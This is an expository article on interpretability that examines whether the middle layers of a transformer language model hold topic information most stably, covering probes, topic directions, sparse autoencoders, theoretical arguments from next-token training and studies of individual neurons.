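# Topic information in the layers of a language model: how far the middle layers are the most stable

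## Layers, topic directions and what it means to be stable

A language model is a neural network that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which pass their input through a stack of layers, a dozen in small models and a hundred or so in some large ones. Each layer adjusts the numbers that stand for the text. Interpretability research tries to establish what those numbers represent, and an old question in the field is which layers hold which kinds of information. The common answer is that the early layers hold word forms and fixed word combinations, the middle layers hold what the text is about, and the late layers hold the choice of the next word.

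If the middle layers hold topic most stably, they are the place to read a document's topic from a model, or to change it. But that claim combines several others, and some can be true of a model while others are false.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An embedding table turns each token into a vector $h_0$, a list of numbers (1,152 of them in Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google). Every layer then does two things at every token position. An attention block fetches information from other positions, and a feedforward block processes what has arrived at each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that after $L$ layers

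$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} u_l ,$$

where $u_l$ is everything that layer $l$ has added. This running vector is the residual stream, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe as the main communication channel of a transformer. At the top of the stack one last matrix turns $h_L$ into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and from those scores come the probabilities.

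Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so whatever the embedding put there remains at the top unless a later layer subtracts it (Ferrando and colleagues list a few components that seem to do this). Saying that "layer 12 holds the topic" should therefore mean that the topic is more prominent or easier to extract there, not that layer 11 lacks it or layer 20 has lost it. The raw size of the topic signal doesn't measure its prominence, because the length of the residual vector grows roughly exponentially with depth, and a larger signal at layer 20 may be a smaller share of the vector.

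Each position in these models attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the vector at the fifth token depends only on tokens one to five. If a match report opens with two paragraphs on the club's bank loan, the model can represent "sport" in those paragraphs only as a guess, at any layer.

### The three-part claim

Researchers compare models of different sizes by relative depth, a layer's number divided by the total number of layers. The early, middle and late layers are the first, second and last thirds of the model.

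The early part of the claim is well supported. Tokenization often splits words into pieces, and the model has to put them back together in some layer. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced this to a two-stage process in the first layer of Llama 2 7B and found the same process in twelve models. It took one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding (now the usual way to mark word order) and five to ten in models that learn a separate vector for each position. Ten layers is the entire first third of a 30-layer model, so where the early layers end depends on the architecture. The early layers also contain neurons that respond to particular word sequences, such as the compound "social security" as distinct from either word alone.

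Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, give the best-known version of the whole account. They deleted single layers, or swapped neighbouring ones, in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Losing the first layer wrecked the predictions, while losing one in the middle did little damage. From this and other measurements they propose four stages: joining tokens into words and entities, building features from context, turning those features into candidate next tokens, and sharpening the final distribution. They add that the boundaries are fuzzy and that stages overlap. (That a model's output survives the loss of a middle layer is a kind of stability too, but it concerns the output, and says nothing about whether topic is steady there.)

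*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that the second half of a model's layers has little influence on later computation and mostly refines the current prediction. But work on the next token starts much earlier. According to *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), the first layer sharply rotates the vectors away from the current token and towards a naive prediction of the next one. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes early layers that promote frequent words as rough guesses, which later layers replace with words that fit the context. The late layers therefore stand out for the quality of their predictions, since the vectors are oriented towards the next token nearly from the first layer.

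Of the three parts, the middle one, about topic, has the least evidence. Lad and colleagues support their feature-building stage with results on place, time, sentiment and truth. Ferrando and colleagues describe "high-level concepts" in the middle layers, though they also cite a study of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, in which high-level context appeared in the attention outputs of layers 7 to 10. Very little of this evidence concerns the topic of a whole document. It is reasonable to guess, but not established, that topic behaves like other abstract properties.

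This account is now built into some research tools as an assumption. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a language model to name clusters of activations. The model is told to treat predicted next tokens as a secondary clue below 40% depth and to weight them heavily from 70% upwards. The paper notes that this is an instruction, not a measured property of the layers. Labels produced this way therefore cannot count as evidence that late layers are about the next token.

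### Reading a topic from a vector

The simplest tool is a topic direction. Take many sports texts and many finance texts, record the vector at layer $l$ for each, and subtract one class mean from the other:

$$d_l = \mu_l^{\text{sport}} - \mu_l^{\text{finance}} .$$

Projecting a new text onto that direction gives its score, $s = (h_l - \mu_l)\cdot d_l / \lVert d_l \rVert$, where $\mu_l$ is the overall mean of the training texts. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) uses this construction at every layer to separate reasoning questions from factual recall.

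A topic direction depends on the class that the topic is contrasted with. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) distinguishes a contrast between two opposites, such as positive and negative sentiment, from a contrast between a property and its absence. Topics have no opposites. "Sport minus finance" and "sport minus everything else" are different directions, and there is no particular reason to expect the first to give a recipe a sensible score. The subtraction also keeps any other differences between the two sets of texts. If the sports texts are match reports and the finance texts are company filings, the direction will encode genre and sentence length as well as topic. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) similarly warns that its own direction, which contrasts harmful with harmless answers, may encode their content or style.

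A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on the vectors of a frozen model. For $K$ topics the linear version is

$$p(\text{topic} \mid h_l) = \text{softmax}(W h_l + b),$$

with $W$ and $b$ fitted to labelled texts and accuracy measured on other texts. The probe can exploit any combination of dimensions that lowers its error, where the difference of means is stuck with one. *Beyond Fixed Directions* compares the two at each layer: if the single direction does as well as the full probe, one direction is an adequate description of the separation, at least for that dataset and model. High accuracy has a limited meaning. It shows that the label correlates with the vector, and Ferrando and colleagues stress that it does not show that the model uses the information. A strong enough probe can also learn the task by itself, which is why careful studies repeat the exercise with randomised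 labels.

Both tools need one vector per text, but the model produces one per token, so the token vectors must be pooled. Mean pooling takes $\bar h_l = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_{l,t}$, and last-token pooling takes $h_{l,n}$, because the last token can attend to the whole text. The misalignment study averages over the tokens of each answer, so that a long answer counts no more than a short one. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) builds its directions from the last token before the model gives its verdict. The choice of pooling can determine the result, though papers often mention it only briefly.

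A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no topic labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's vectors out of a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

$$f(h) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} f(h) + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The encoder produces $f(h)$, a long list of feature activations, most of them zero because the function $\sigma$ removes values that are negative or too small. The decoder adds up the corresponding directions. Training minimises

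$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert f(h) \rVert_1 ,$$

that is, the rebuilding error plus a charge for using features. With a large $\alpha$, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, explain, the dictionary becomes sparser and loses information; with a small one it rebuilds well and becomes hard to interpret. Another design drops the charge and simply keeps the $k$ strongest features. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which examines a model that sorts news into world, sports, business and science, 8 of 6,144 features can be active on a token. The dictionary arrives without names. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, keep the two things apart: a feature is a number, a concept is a description in words, and someone has to inspect the texts that switch a feature on before calling it "football".

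### Five things "stable" can mean

1. The topic can be read off. A probe at that layer names it correctly for texts outside its training set.
2. It stays constant over the tokens of a document. The score at token 40 is close to the score at token 400.
3. It survives rewording or translation.
4. It transfers to other corpora, so that a direction from news articles works on forum posts.
5. Its direction persists from one layer to the next.

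Published comparisons of layers lean heavily on the ability to read the topic off. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, describes the dominant habit as a hunt for the single layer where a probe or a difference of means separates two classes best, and measures that separation with

$$S(l) = \frac{\lVert \mu_l^{A} - \mu_l^{B} \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_l^{A} + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_l^{B}\right)}} ,$$

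the gap between the class means over the typical spread inside a class. ($\Sigma$ is the covariance of a class, and its trace $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ adds up the variance over all dimensions.) The seven concepts in that work are things like certainty and negation, not topics, and its second version retracts claims from the first, but the measure is a clear one. On topic proper, *Deep de Finetti* (2023) trained probes to recover a document's mixture of topics and found earlier and later layers about equally good. It also tried the probes at a hundred positions within documents. They did worse at tokens that the model had found hard to predict, so a topic that is readable on average need not be equally readable throughout.

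Topic labels and features can easily look constant across tokens because of the method that produces them. In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, Mallagundla and Patel (2026) built monitors that give each token of a response one of seven business topics. Monitors that work directly on residual-stream vectors reached macro-F1 scores (accuracy balanced across topics) of 95 to 97.5. These high scores come from the last ten layers of the model, where a strict reading of the three-part claim would not predict them, but the paper used no other layers, so it can't show which depth works best. The monitors also use earlier tokens. One carries a running state, one covers a window of 379 tokens, and one has access to the entire text so far, so a steady sequence of labels may owe as much to that memory as to the vectors. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has the same problem. It measures how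 far a feature jumps between neighbouring tokens, and its slow features score about 0.03 to 0.05, where lower is smoother. The token-by-token activations underneath them score 0.21 to 0.26, so the smoothness comes from adding them up over time. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), features hold fairly steady within each of four spliced texts and switch at the joins, as a constant topic signal would, but there too the training rewards smoothness.

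High held-out accuracy is weak evidence that a probe will still work on reworded texts. If the word "striker" identifies sports texts in the training set, it will also identify them in the held-out set, so the probe will score well there but may fail on a match report that doesn't use the word. Translation is a harder test because a text and its translation share hardly any tokens.

A monitor can read topics well on the kind of text it was trained on and still fail on other text. Mallagundla and Patel tested this by training monitors on text from a larger model and then applying them to text that Gemma 3 wrote. On the 4B model, they compared a monitor that used the SAE features with the highest total activation to one that picked features afresh at each token. The first trailed the second by 5 points on the training kind of text. On Gemma's own writing, it trailed by 25 points in the share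 of tokens labelled with a requested topic. Picking features by how far their means differ between topics, relative to their spread within a topic, raised that share from 69% to 95%.

Persistence from layer to layer needs a baseline. Averages of sums are sums of averages, so the topic direction obeys the same equation as the residual stream:

$$d_L = d_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\bar u_l^{\text{sport}} - \bar u_l^{\text{finance}}\right).$$

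The topic directions at neighbouring layers, $d_{l-1}$ and $d_l$, are sums that share every term but one. Henry tracks persistence with the cosine between them, where 1 means the direction doesn't turn at all. The architecture keeps this cosine near 1 whenever a layer adds little that differs between the topics, so only a drop, or a high cosine between distant layers, is informative. SAE features can persist less than this cosine suggests. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues trained a single SAE on all layers at once, expecting a feature that was active at a token to stay active in later layers, but found that features were often active at only one layer.

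### Four tokens and a long document

An invented example shows how much being able to read off a topic can differ from the topic's score staying constant across tokens. We score each token of the four-token text "The striker limped off" along a sport-minus-finance direction at three depths. A finance text has the same scores with the signs reversed.

| Layer | Sports text, token by token | Text mean | Gap between text means | Spread within a text | Gap ÷ spread | Tokens above zero |
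|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0, 4, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.73 | 1.2 | 1 of 4 |
| Middle | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 2.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 4 of 4 |
| Late | 1, 5, −1, 3 | 2 | 4 | 2.24 | 1.8 | 3 of 4 |

The spread is the standard deviation over the four tokens. In the early layer, only one of the four tokens carries topic information. In the late layer, the topic is present but mixed with information for predicting the next token, and at "limped", where the next token is "off", the score points to finance. Only the middle layer represents the topic of the text rather than of a single word in it.

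When the token values are averaged over each text, the means are 1, 2.5 and 2 for sport and −1, −2.5 and −2 for finance, so a threshold at zero sorts both texts correctly at all three depths. If tokens vary independently, the spread of an average over $n$ tokens is the spread of one token divided by $\sqrt n$. For documents of 400 tokens with the same token-level pattern, the ratios in the table therefore grow twentyfold, to about 23, 200 and 36. Even at the lowest ratio, each text mean is more than eleven spreads from the threshold, so a probe on mean-pooled vectors would be essentially perfect at every depth.

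The early row describes a realistic case. *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* (2023) proves, for a simplified model of topical text, that word embeddings can encode topic structure even when attention only averages uniformly. In this setting, words from the same topic end up with more similar embeddings. Averaging these embeddings amounts to counting topical words, which is an old and quite effective way to classify documents and doesn't require a layer that represents a document's topic.

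Last-token pooling avoids the averaging, but its result depends on which token happens to come last. In the example, the last score is 0 in the early layer, so the method misses the topic, and 3 in the late layer, so it detects the topic. If the text had ended at "limped", the late layer would have given the wrong answer.

The ranking can reverse in real documents. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so their noise averages out more slowly than under the square-root rule. Documents on the same topic also differ in ways that averaging cannot remove. For example, one sports article may be about a final and another about a stadium's debts. Suppose the text means of sports articles have a spread of 1 in the middle layer and 0.5 in the late layer. Over 400 tokens, the gap between topics is then 5 times the total spread in the middle layer and nearly 8 times in the late layer. The pooled probe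 therefore separates the topics better in the late layer, although the middle layer is much steadier from token to token.

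## Theory: what next-token training asks of each depth

Training adjusts a language model's weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next, so a representation of topic can arise only because it helps with that prediction or as a by-product of something that does. Elementary probability shows how much it helps. Which layers it helps in is harder to determine and depends on how transformers pass information between positions.

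### Topic as evidence about the next word

Suppose that every text has one topic $z$. Suppose also that, given the topic and the last few words $c$, the rest of the text carries no further information about the next word $w$. Then

$$p(w \mid \text{text}) = \sum_z p(z \mid \text{text})\; p(w \mid z, c).$$

The factor $p(z \mid \text{text})$ is the probability of each topic given all the text so far. The factor $p(w \mid z, c)$ is the probability of each word at this point in the sentence, given the topic. A model that gets the left-hand side right behaves as if it had estimated the topic, whether or not any vector inside it has a component that could be labelled "finance".

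Take two topics, finance and rivers, equally likely at the outset, and a text with four content words that are each three times as likely in a finance text. If the words are independent given the topic, the odds multiply:

$$\frac{p(\text{finance} \mid \text{text})}{p(\text{rivers} \mid \text{text})} = 3^4 = 81 .$$

Odds of 81 to 1 give a probability of 81/82, or about 0.988, that the topic is finance. Suppose "loan" has probability 0.02 as the next word when the topic is finance and 0.0002 when it is rivers. The model then predicts "loan" with probability $0.988 \times 0.02 + 0.012 \times 0.0002 \approx 0.0198$, compared with 0.0101 if it had no information about the topic. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, so the evidence from four words lowers the loss by about 0.67 each time "loan" comes next. Complete certainty about the topic would lower it by only another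 0.01, so a rough estimate provides most of the benefit.

On a logarithmic scale the evidence adds up, with each of the four words contributing $\log 3$. Attention suits this kind of sum because it combines contributions from many positions in one step. But an attention head that spreads its weight evenly returns the average, which is $\log 3$ whether there are four such words or forty. The average is enough to determine which topic the evidence favors, but determining how confident the prediction should be also requires the number of words.

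Independence is a strong assumption, and collocations break it. If the four words are two fixed pairs, such as "interest rate" and "hedge fund", and the second word of each pair is almost certain given the first, the evidence favours finance by only 9 to 1, and the probability of finance should be 0.9. A model that counts all four words separately will be overconfident. Good topic estimates therefore depend partly on early layers recognising word combinations.

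### Formal results on learning topics

*Deep de Finetti* derives its version of the topic sum from a theorem about exchangeable sequences, those whose probability stays the same however one shuffles the words. De Finetti's theorem lets us treat such a sequence as independent draws from a hidden distribution $\theta$, and it follows that

$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}) = \int p(x_{n+1} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid x_{1:n})\, d\theta .$$

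Here $\theta$ can be a mixture of topics, and the local context no longer appears. The paper acknowledges that English is not exchangeable but argues that topic, unlike grammar, depends little on word order. This is plausible, but it means the theorem applies to real text only by analogy.

The experiments take their topics from latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), an older statistical model in which a document is a mixture of topics and a topic is a distribution over words. On artificial documents of 100 words, a linear probe on a small next-token transformer found the dominant topic 82.8% of the time in the easiest setting. LDA itself reached 87%, and a table of word vectors trained directly on the topic task reached 85.8%, so context did not help in these data. To test whether the transformer merely gave each word a distinct code, leaving the probe to learn which words belong to which topic,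 the researchers trained five transformers, each on a different set of topics, and probed each one for all five sets. The probes did well only on the topics that the transformer had seen in training.

On real newsgroup posts, with 20 LDA topics, the probe scored 61.4% on GPT-2 and 62.6% on Llama 2, against 27.3% on a GPT-2 with random weights. On Wikipedia articles, the best model scored 88.5%, but the random network scored 58.1%, so a good part of the Wikipedia result evidently doesn't depend on training the language model. The Wikipedia validation set also held only 60 documents.

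These scores come from the final layer, averaged over tokens, so topic was readable at the very top of models trained for prediction. Any theory that late layers lose topic information has to account for this. The paper also measured the link between topic and prediction in a regression on about 700,000 tokens from GPT-2. When the probe had the topic right, the perplexity measure (lower means better prediction) was 0.15 lower, after controlling for the document and the position in it. The same measure fell by 0.78 from the start of a document to its end. The link is modest, and a correlation can't show that the topic estimate caused the better prediction.

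*How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* studies how training arrives at such representations. Its proofs assume that each word belongs to exactly one topic, documents are infinitely long, and the model has a single layer with no residual connection or normalisation. They also assume that the model is trained with squared error to fill in masked words from the context on both sides, rather than to predict the next word. The paper proves that word embeddings can encode topic when attention is uniform, and it proves related results for attention. When the embeddings are frozen as arbitrary codes, the matrix that determines what one position passes to another develops a block pattern, in which each visible word contributes more to predicting words from its own topic than words from other topics. When that matrix is fixed and a document contains enough topics, the best attention weights are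 higher on average between words that share a topic.

In simulations, the block pattern formed during roughly the first 400 training steps, while attention stayed nearly uniform, and the attention weights began to differentiate only afterwards. Pretrained models showed the same preference. BERT's attention between different words of the same topic was 1.32 times its attention between words of different topics. The ratio was 1.40 for RoBERTa and 2.14 for Electra, while a randomly initialised BERT showed no difference. This comparison assigned each word to a single topic and concentrated on relatively unambiguous words, so it largely excludes words like "bank". Topic structure can thus be in the embedding table, in attention or in both, and one layer is enough to hold it. However, the theorem covers only a one-layer model, so it doesn't predict what happens in the middle of a 40-layer one.

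A follow-up to *Deep de Finetti* is more specific about what a model has to keep. Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, use the notion of a predictive sufficient statistic, a summary $s$ of the text so far with

$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}) = p(x_{n+1} \mid s(x_{1:n})).$$

In the finance example, the belief of 0.988 and the local context together form such a summary, and the four words that produced the belief can be discarded. The three-layer transformers that Zhang and colleagues trained on artificial sequences seemed to keep summaries and discard details. In one test, a probe on the tenth token recovered the mean and spread of the first ten values well and the tenth value perfectly, but its estimates of the other nine were very noisy. In another, each sequence consisted of points from one of 784 possible rectangles, which stood in for topics. A probe identified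 the right rectangle 87.3% of the time after 20 points and 99.5% after 50.

They also tried sequences whose hidden state can change at every step. A probe recovered the model's belief about the upcoming state with 90.8% accuracy from the vector at a given position, but recovered that same, now outdated belief with only 66.6% accuracy from the vector one position later. A document's topic changes slowly if at all, so the belief at one token is still nearly right at the next. This is a theoretical reason to expect a steady topic signal across a document's tokens, in whichever layers hold the belief.

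The most recent theory shows that identifying the topic isn't the only way to make topical predictions. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, analyse documents in which one of $D$ topics generates every word independently from a vocabulary of $K$ words. The ideal predictor for known topics is the topic sum above. Its remaining loss from uncertainty about the topic shrinks exponentially with the length of the text, and it needs on the order of $\log D$ words to identify the topic. If the finance example had a thousand topics instead of two, and each word favoured the true topic 3 to 1 over every rival, ten words would give odds of 59 to 1 in favour of the true topic over the other 999 combined, so a paragraph should be more than enough to identify it.

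The rival solution knows no topics. It counts how often each word has occurred and adds one:

$$r(w \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{C_w + 1}{t + K},$$

where $C_w$ is the count of word $w$ among the $t$ words so far. This rule works for topics that never appeared in training, but it learns slowly, since it needs about as many words as the vocabulary has entries before it predicts much. Cagnetta and Christensen trained one-block transformers with a vocabulary of 64 words. With 32 topics, the model matched the topic sum. With 8,192 topics, it matched the counting rule. More training text moves a model from counting to topics once the training tokens outnumber $D \times K$.

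Real models presumably do some of both, as both "this text is about finance" and "this text has used the word *loan* three times" raise the probability of "loan". A direction that separates finance texts from sports texts may then partly reflect a record of recent words. A rewording test could tell the two apart. (The mixture of topics has a further use in interpretability, in a derivation of sparse autoencoders as topic models.)

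### Why the estimate takes several layers

None of these theories requires a deep model, because their artificial documents have no word pieces, no grammar and no ambiguous words. The first layer's attention block can use only token embeddings from other positions. In real text, the embedding of "bank" is the same in "river bank" and "bank loan", and if the tokenizer splits "mortgage" into "mort" and "gage", neither piece is good evidence for finance.

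The model first joins the tokens that make up a word. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) measured how strongly the second token of a two-token word attends to the first. Attention was high in the first two or three layers and then fell by up to about 90%, which fits the early word assembly that Busigin and Pinter traced. Once a position represents "mortgage" as a word, other positions can use it as evidence of the topic.

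Each layer allows one round of exchange between positions. If a word's meaning depends on a neighbour, and the topic depends on that meaning, estimating the topic takes at least two rounds. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained two-layer models on a toy task with this structure. The task was to find which token most often followed "A" in the first half of a sequence. The natural solution uses one attention layer to mark the positions that come after an "A" and another to collect the marked tokens. Disambiguating finance words and then counting them takes the same two steps, although a topic estimate depends less on the first step, since most content words are fairly informative even without their neighbours.

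The first layer can give a crude bag-of-words estimate of the topic, and later layers can improve it as they combine tokens into words and phrases. The theory doesn't determine how many layers this takes. If the necessary exchange of information between tokens fits into the first third of the layers, the estimate could be nearly complete before the middle layers begin.

### Which vectors later positions can read

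Attention in layer $l+1$ reads the vectors that earlier positions have at layer $l$. The vector $h_{l,t}$, at layer $l$ and position $t$, can therefore influence later predictions through the $L-l$ attention blocks that are still to come. For the top vector $h_{L,t}$ there are none. It goes to the output matrix, produces the prediction at position $t$, and has no other use. (When the model writes text, the token it picks does return as input, but the vector behind the choice does not.)

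The gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust the model, has the same structure. With $\ell_j$ for the loss on the prediction at position $j$, and $\ell$ for the total,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_{l,t}} = \frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial h_{l,t}} + \sum_{j>t} \frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial h_{l,t}} ,$$

and at $l = L$ the sum over later positions is exactly zero. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, use the term pre-caching for what that sum can teach a model, namely to compute something at one position because a later position will want it. A topic estimate stored halfway up can spare later tokens the trouble of gathering the evidence again. Stored at the top, it can't help them.

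In practice, later positions seem to stop using information from earlier ones well below the top layer. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested four language models on four tasks, replacing the vectors of earlier tokens at a chosen layer, for instance with random ones. In the final 30 to 50% of the layers, this often reduced performance little or not at all. In lower layers, it could reduce performance to chance. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* reports a similar result for Llama 3.1 70B on school mathematics problems, where skipping a layer in the second half hardly changed the predictions at later positions. Neither experiment measured topic information, so the late vectors may still have contained plenty of it that later tokens didn't use.

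The best theoretical argument for the middle layers is that the model needs some layers to estimate the topic, and the estimate is more useful to later tokens when more layers remain to use it. If topic information is mainly useful to later tokens, it should be strongest somewhere between the bottom layer and the last layer at which those tokens use it.

But topic information also helps predict the very next word, so training favors keeping it through the last layer. Wu and colleagues use the term breadcrumbs for features that the model computes for its present prediction and that also turn out to be useful at later positions. To test how well a model can do with breadcrumbs alone, they trained models of GPT-2's size with the gradient between positions blocked, so that training could not shape the computation at one position to help prediction at another. The loss rose from 3.28 to 3.40.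 A model with no access to earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the blocked model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. If topic behaves like the average useful feature in that experiment, the argument that the model computes topic for later positions is much weaker.

That condition is very uncertain. The training sequences were 64 tokens long, too short for the topic of a whole document to matter much, and in tests on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, blocking raised the loss more in larger models. Rofin and colleagues found a far larger increase on simple children's stories, from 2.53 to 3.29, though grammatical features were hardly affected. The only feature that relied on pre-caching was a token's position in the complete story, which is also the closest thing in that study to a property of the whole document. They then removed SAE features from Gemma 2 2B one at a time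 and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. The features with the largest differences, in either direction, mainly concerned code and formal structure. Topic wasn't a separate category in this analysis, so how much it depends on being used at later positions remains unmeasured.

### Should the late layers lose the topic?

Storing the topic in the top layers doesn't help later tokens, but deleting it may not help either, and some layer would have to learn to subtract it. Wu and colleagues dissected a toy model whose task was to add up the sines of the ten previous inputs. The vector just before the output still held leftovers from lower layers, including the sine of the current input, which only later positions would need. The output matrix filtered these leftovers out.

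A language model can ignore less of the information in its final vector, because its output matrix uses that vector to score tens of thousands of tokens or more. The vector has far fewer dimensions than there are tokens, and almost every direction in it affects some token's score. Irrelevant information left in the vector therefore slightly worsens the predictions. Consistent with this, Rofin and colleagues found that in OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on move lists from the board game Othello, probes read a board square more accurately at every layer if it affected the legal next moves. The gap widened with depth, and they suggest that the deepest layers adapt most closely to the immediate prediction.

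Topic is usually on the relevant side of that divide. In the finance example, let $\gamma$ be the belief that the text is about finance. The top vector has to deliver

$$p(\text{loan}) = 0.02\,\gamma + 0.0002\,(1-\gamma) = 0.0002 + 0.0198\,\gamma ,$$

and anyone who knows this probability can solve for $\gamma$. A model can't predict "loan" correctly and at the same time have discarded the topic. Things are different after "as a matter of", where "fact" is about equally likely in a text on finance and a text on rivers. There $\gamma$ cancels out, and a top vector with no trace of the topic would predict just as well. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) builds this into its definition of a sufficient summary, which covers the next token, "not … the whole future": whatever leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged is irrelevant to the loss.

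The theory therefore predicts that topic information increases over the early layers. It allows a late decrease at tokens where the local context settles the next word, but rules out a complete loss where the choice of word depends on the topic. Even where the information remains, its form may change. For example, a middle layer might represent finance as a single direction, while the top layer represents it as higher scores for "loan", "credit" and "interest" wherever the grammar allows a noun. A probe trained on the middle layer would then fail at the top layer even though the topic information was still present, and a new linear probe trained on the top layer might or might not find it.

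For the same reason, the upper layers should show a larger drop in token-to-token steadiness than in the accuracy of a probe on averaged vectors. The topic's usefulness for predicting the next token varies within every sentence, and averaging over a long document hides this variation. The good final-layer scores in *Deep de Finetti* fit this account. A sharp late drop in probe accuracy on averaged vectors would be harder to explain from training incentives alone. It would be a reason to examine the geometry of the stack, including compression in the middle layers and attention sinks (tokens that draw heavy attention whatever they contain).

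## Looking at neurons and reading layers through the vocabulary

Theory predicts that topic information builds up over the early layers and mostly persists to the top layer. Researchers have looked for this pattern by checking which texts activate individual units at each depth, and by translating each layer's vector into words from the model's vocabulary. Most of the well-known results come from small models and predate 2025. Results from 2026 show the same broad pattern, but with a much wider middle region.

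### Neurons for word combinations

The feedforward block of each layer contains thousands of neurons. Neuron $i$ takes the vector $x$ that arrives at a position and computes an activation $n_i$, and the block adds up the results:

$$n_i = g(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i n_i v_i .$$

The input weights $w_i$ determine which vectors activate the neuron, the bias $b_i$ sets the threshold, and the function $g$ maps negative values to zero or close to zero. The output weights $v_i$ are the direction that the neuron adds to the residual stream. Ferrando and colleagues explain that because $g$ acts on each neuron separately, a single neuron is more likely to have its own meaning than a single dimension of a vector that has not passed through such a function.

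Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched for meaningful neurons in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their method, sparse probing, trains a linear probe on at most $k$ neurons. They selected the neurons whose average activation differed most between texts with and without a property, and trained a probe on them. They then repeatedly dropped the neurons with the smallest coefficients and retrained, lowering $k$ in steps from 256 to 1. If the probe still works at $k = 1$, one neuron is enough to detect the property. They scored the probes by F1, which is high only if a probe finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms.

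Compound words are a good test of the early layers, because "social security" means something that neither word means alone. The researchers took 21 such pairs and looked for neurons that respond to the pair but not to either word next to a different word. Many neurons distinguished these cases almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated word sequences. One neuron in the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven" (presumably the start of "Covenant").

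Several neurons together can still identify the pair. When the researchers added the activations of three neurons from the same layer, the sum separated "social security" from nearly all other word combinations. If each neuron responded to 1% of all word pairs, independently of the other two, only one pair in a million would activate all three. This scheme suits word pairs because only one pair can end at any given position, so the neurons never have to represent two compounds at once.

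The weights support the same conclusion. A neuron that responds to two words together but to neither alone needs a high threshold. With a weight of 10 for each word and a bias of −15, for example, one word gives a sum of −5 and both give 5. Gurnee and colleagues' idealised version of this scheme predicts large input weights and large negative biases. They found this combination in every model, mainly in the first quarter of the layers. This evidence doesn't depend on which 21 compounds they chose, although neurons with some other function could have similar weights.

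### Neurons for a kind of text

Gurnee and colleagues expected dedicated neurons for properties that hold over most of a text, because confusing such a property with another would make many predictions worse. They probed for the language of European Parliament proceedings, the programming language of GitHub files and the source of documents in the training corpus. They averaged each neuron's activation over the tokens to get one value per text. They found neurons that activate almost exclusively in French text, in Go code or in US patent documents, and most neurons of this kind were in the middle layers. Averages don't distinguish a neuron for French from a neuron for French nouns, so they also recorded the activation at every token.

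These neurons seem to help with ambiguous tokens. Many programming languages have the keyword "return", and one neuron in layer 6 of the 16-layer Pythia 1B responds to it only in Go code. A finance neuron could do the same for "bank".

But French, Go and patents are not topics, since a French text can be about football or interest rates. Each of these categories also has its own vocabulary or formatting, which makes it easier to recognise than a topic. The study came closest to topics with a search for athletes' names, which found neurons that respond to words related to a particular sport in general, although the hockey neuron seems to be about Canada. This result comes from averaging each neuron's activation for every word in the vocabulary, so it doesn't show whether the neuron stays active at "the" or "after" in a match report, as a steady topic signal would.

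To test whether the models use the context neurons, the researchers fixed one at zero and measured the loss. In the 70-million-parameter model, this raised the loss on French text by an average of 8%, with little effect on other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the increase was 0.2%. The larger model has about 44 times as many neurons, so the effect of one neuron shrank roughly in proportion. A neuron in a large model can therefore detect French very well but have almost no effect on the output.

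### Semantic patterns in the upper layers

An earlier study, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), found the meaningful patterns in higher layers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues randomly chose ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, and collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each neuron most. Graduate students in language processing described every pattern that occurred in at least three of the 25, and labelled it "shallow" if it consisted of recurring words or "semantic" if it was a recurring topic.

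The annotators found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Surface patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9. For example, one neuron in layer 1 responded to sentence beginnings that end in "substitutes". A neuron in layer 6 combined surface and semantic patterns, responding to military texts that end in "base" or "bases". Semantic patterns became more common from layer 10 to layer 16 (relative depth 0.63 to 1), and one neuron in the top layer responded to text about television shows.

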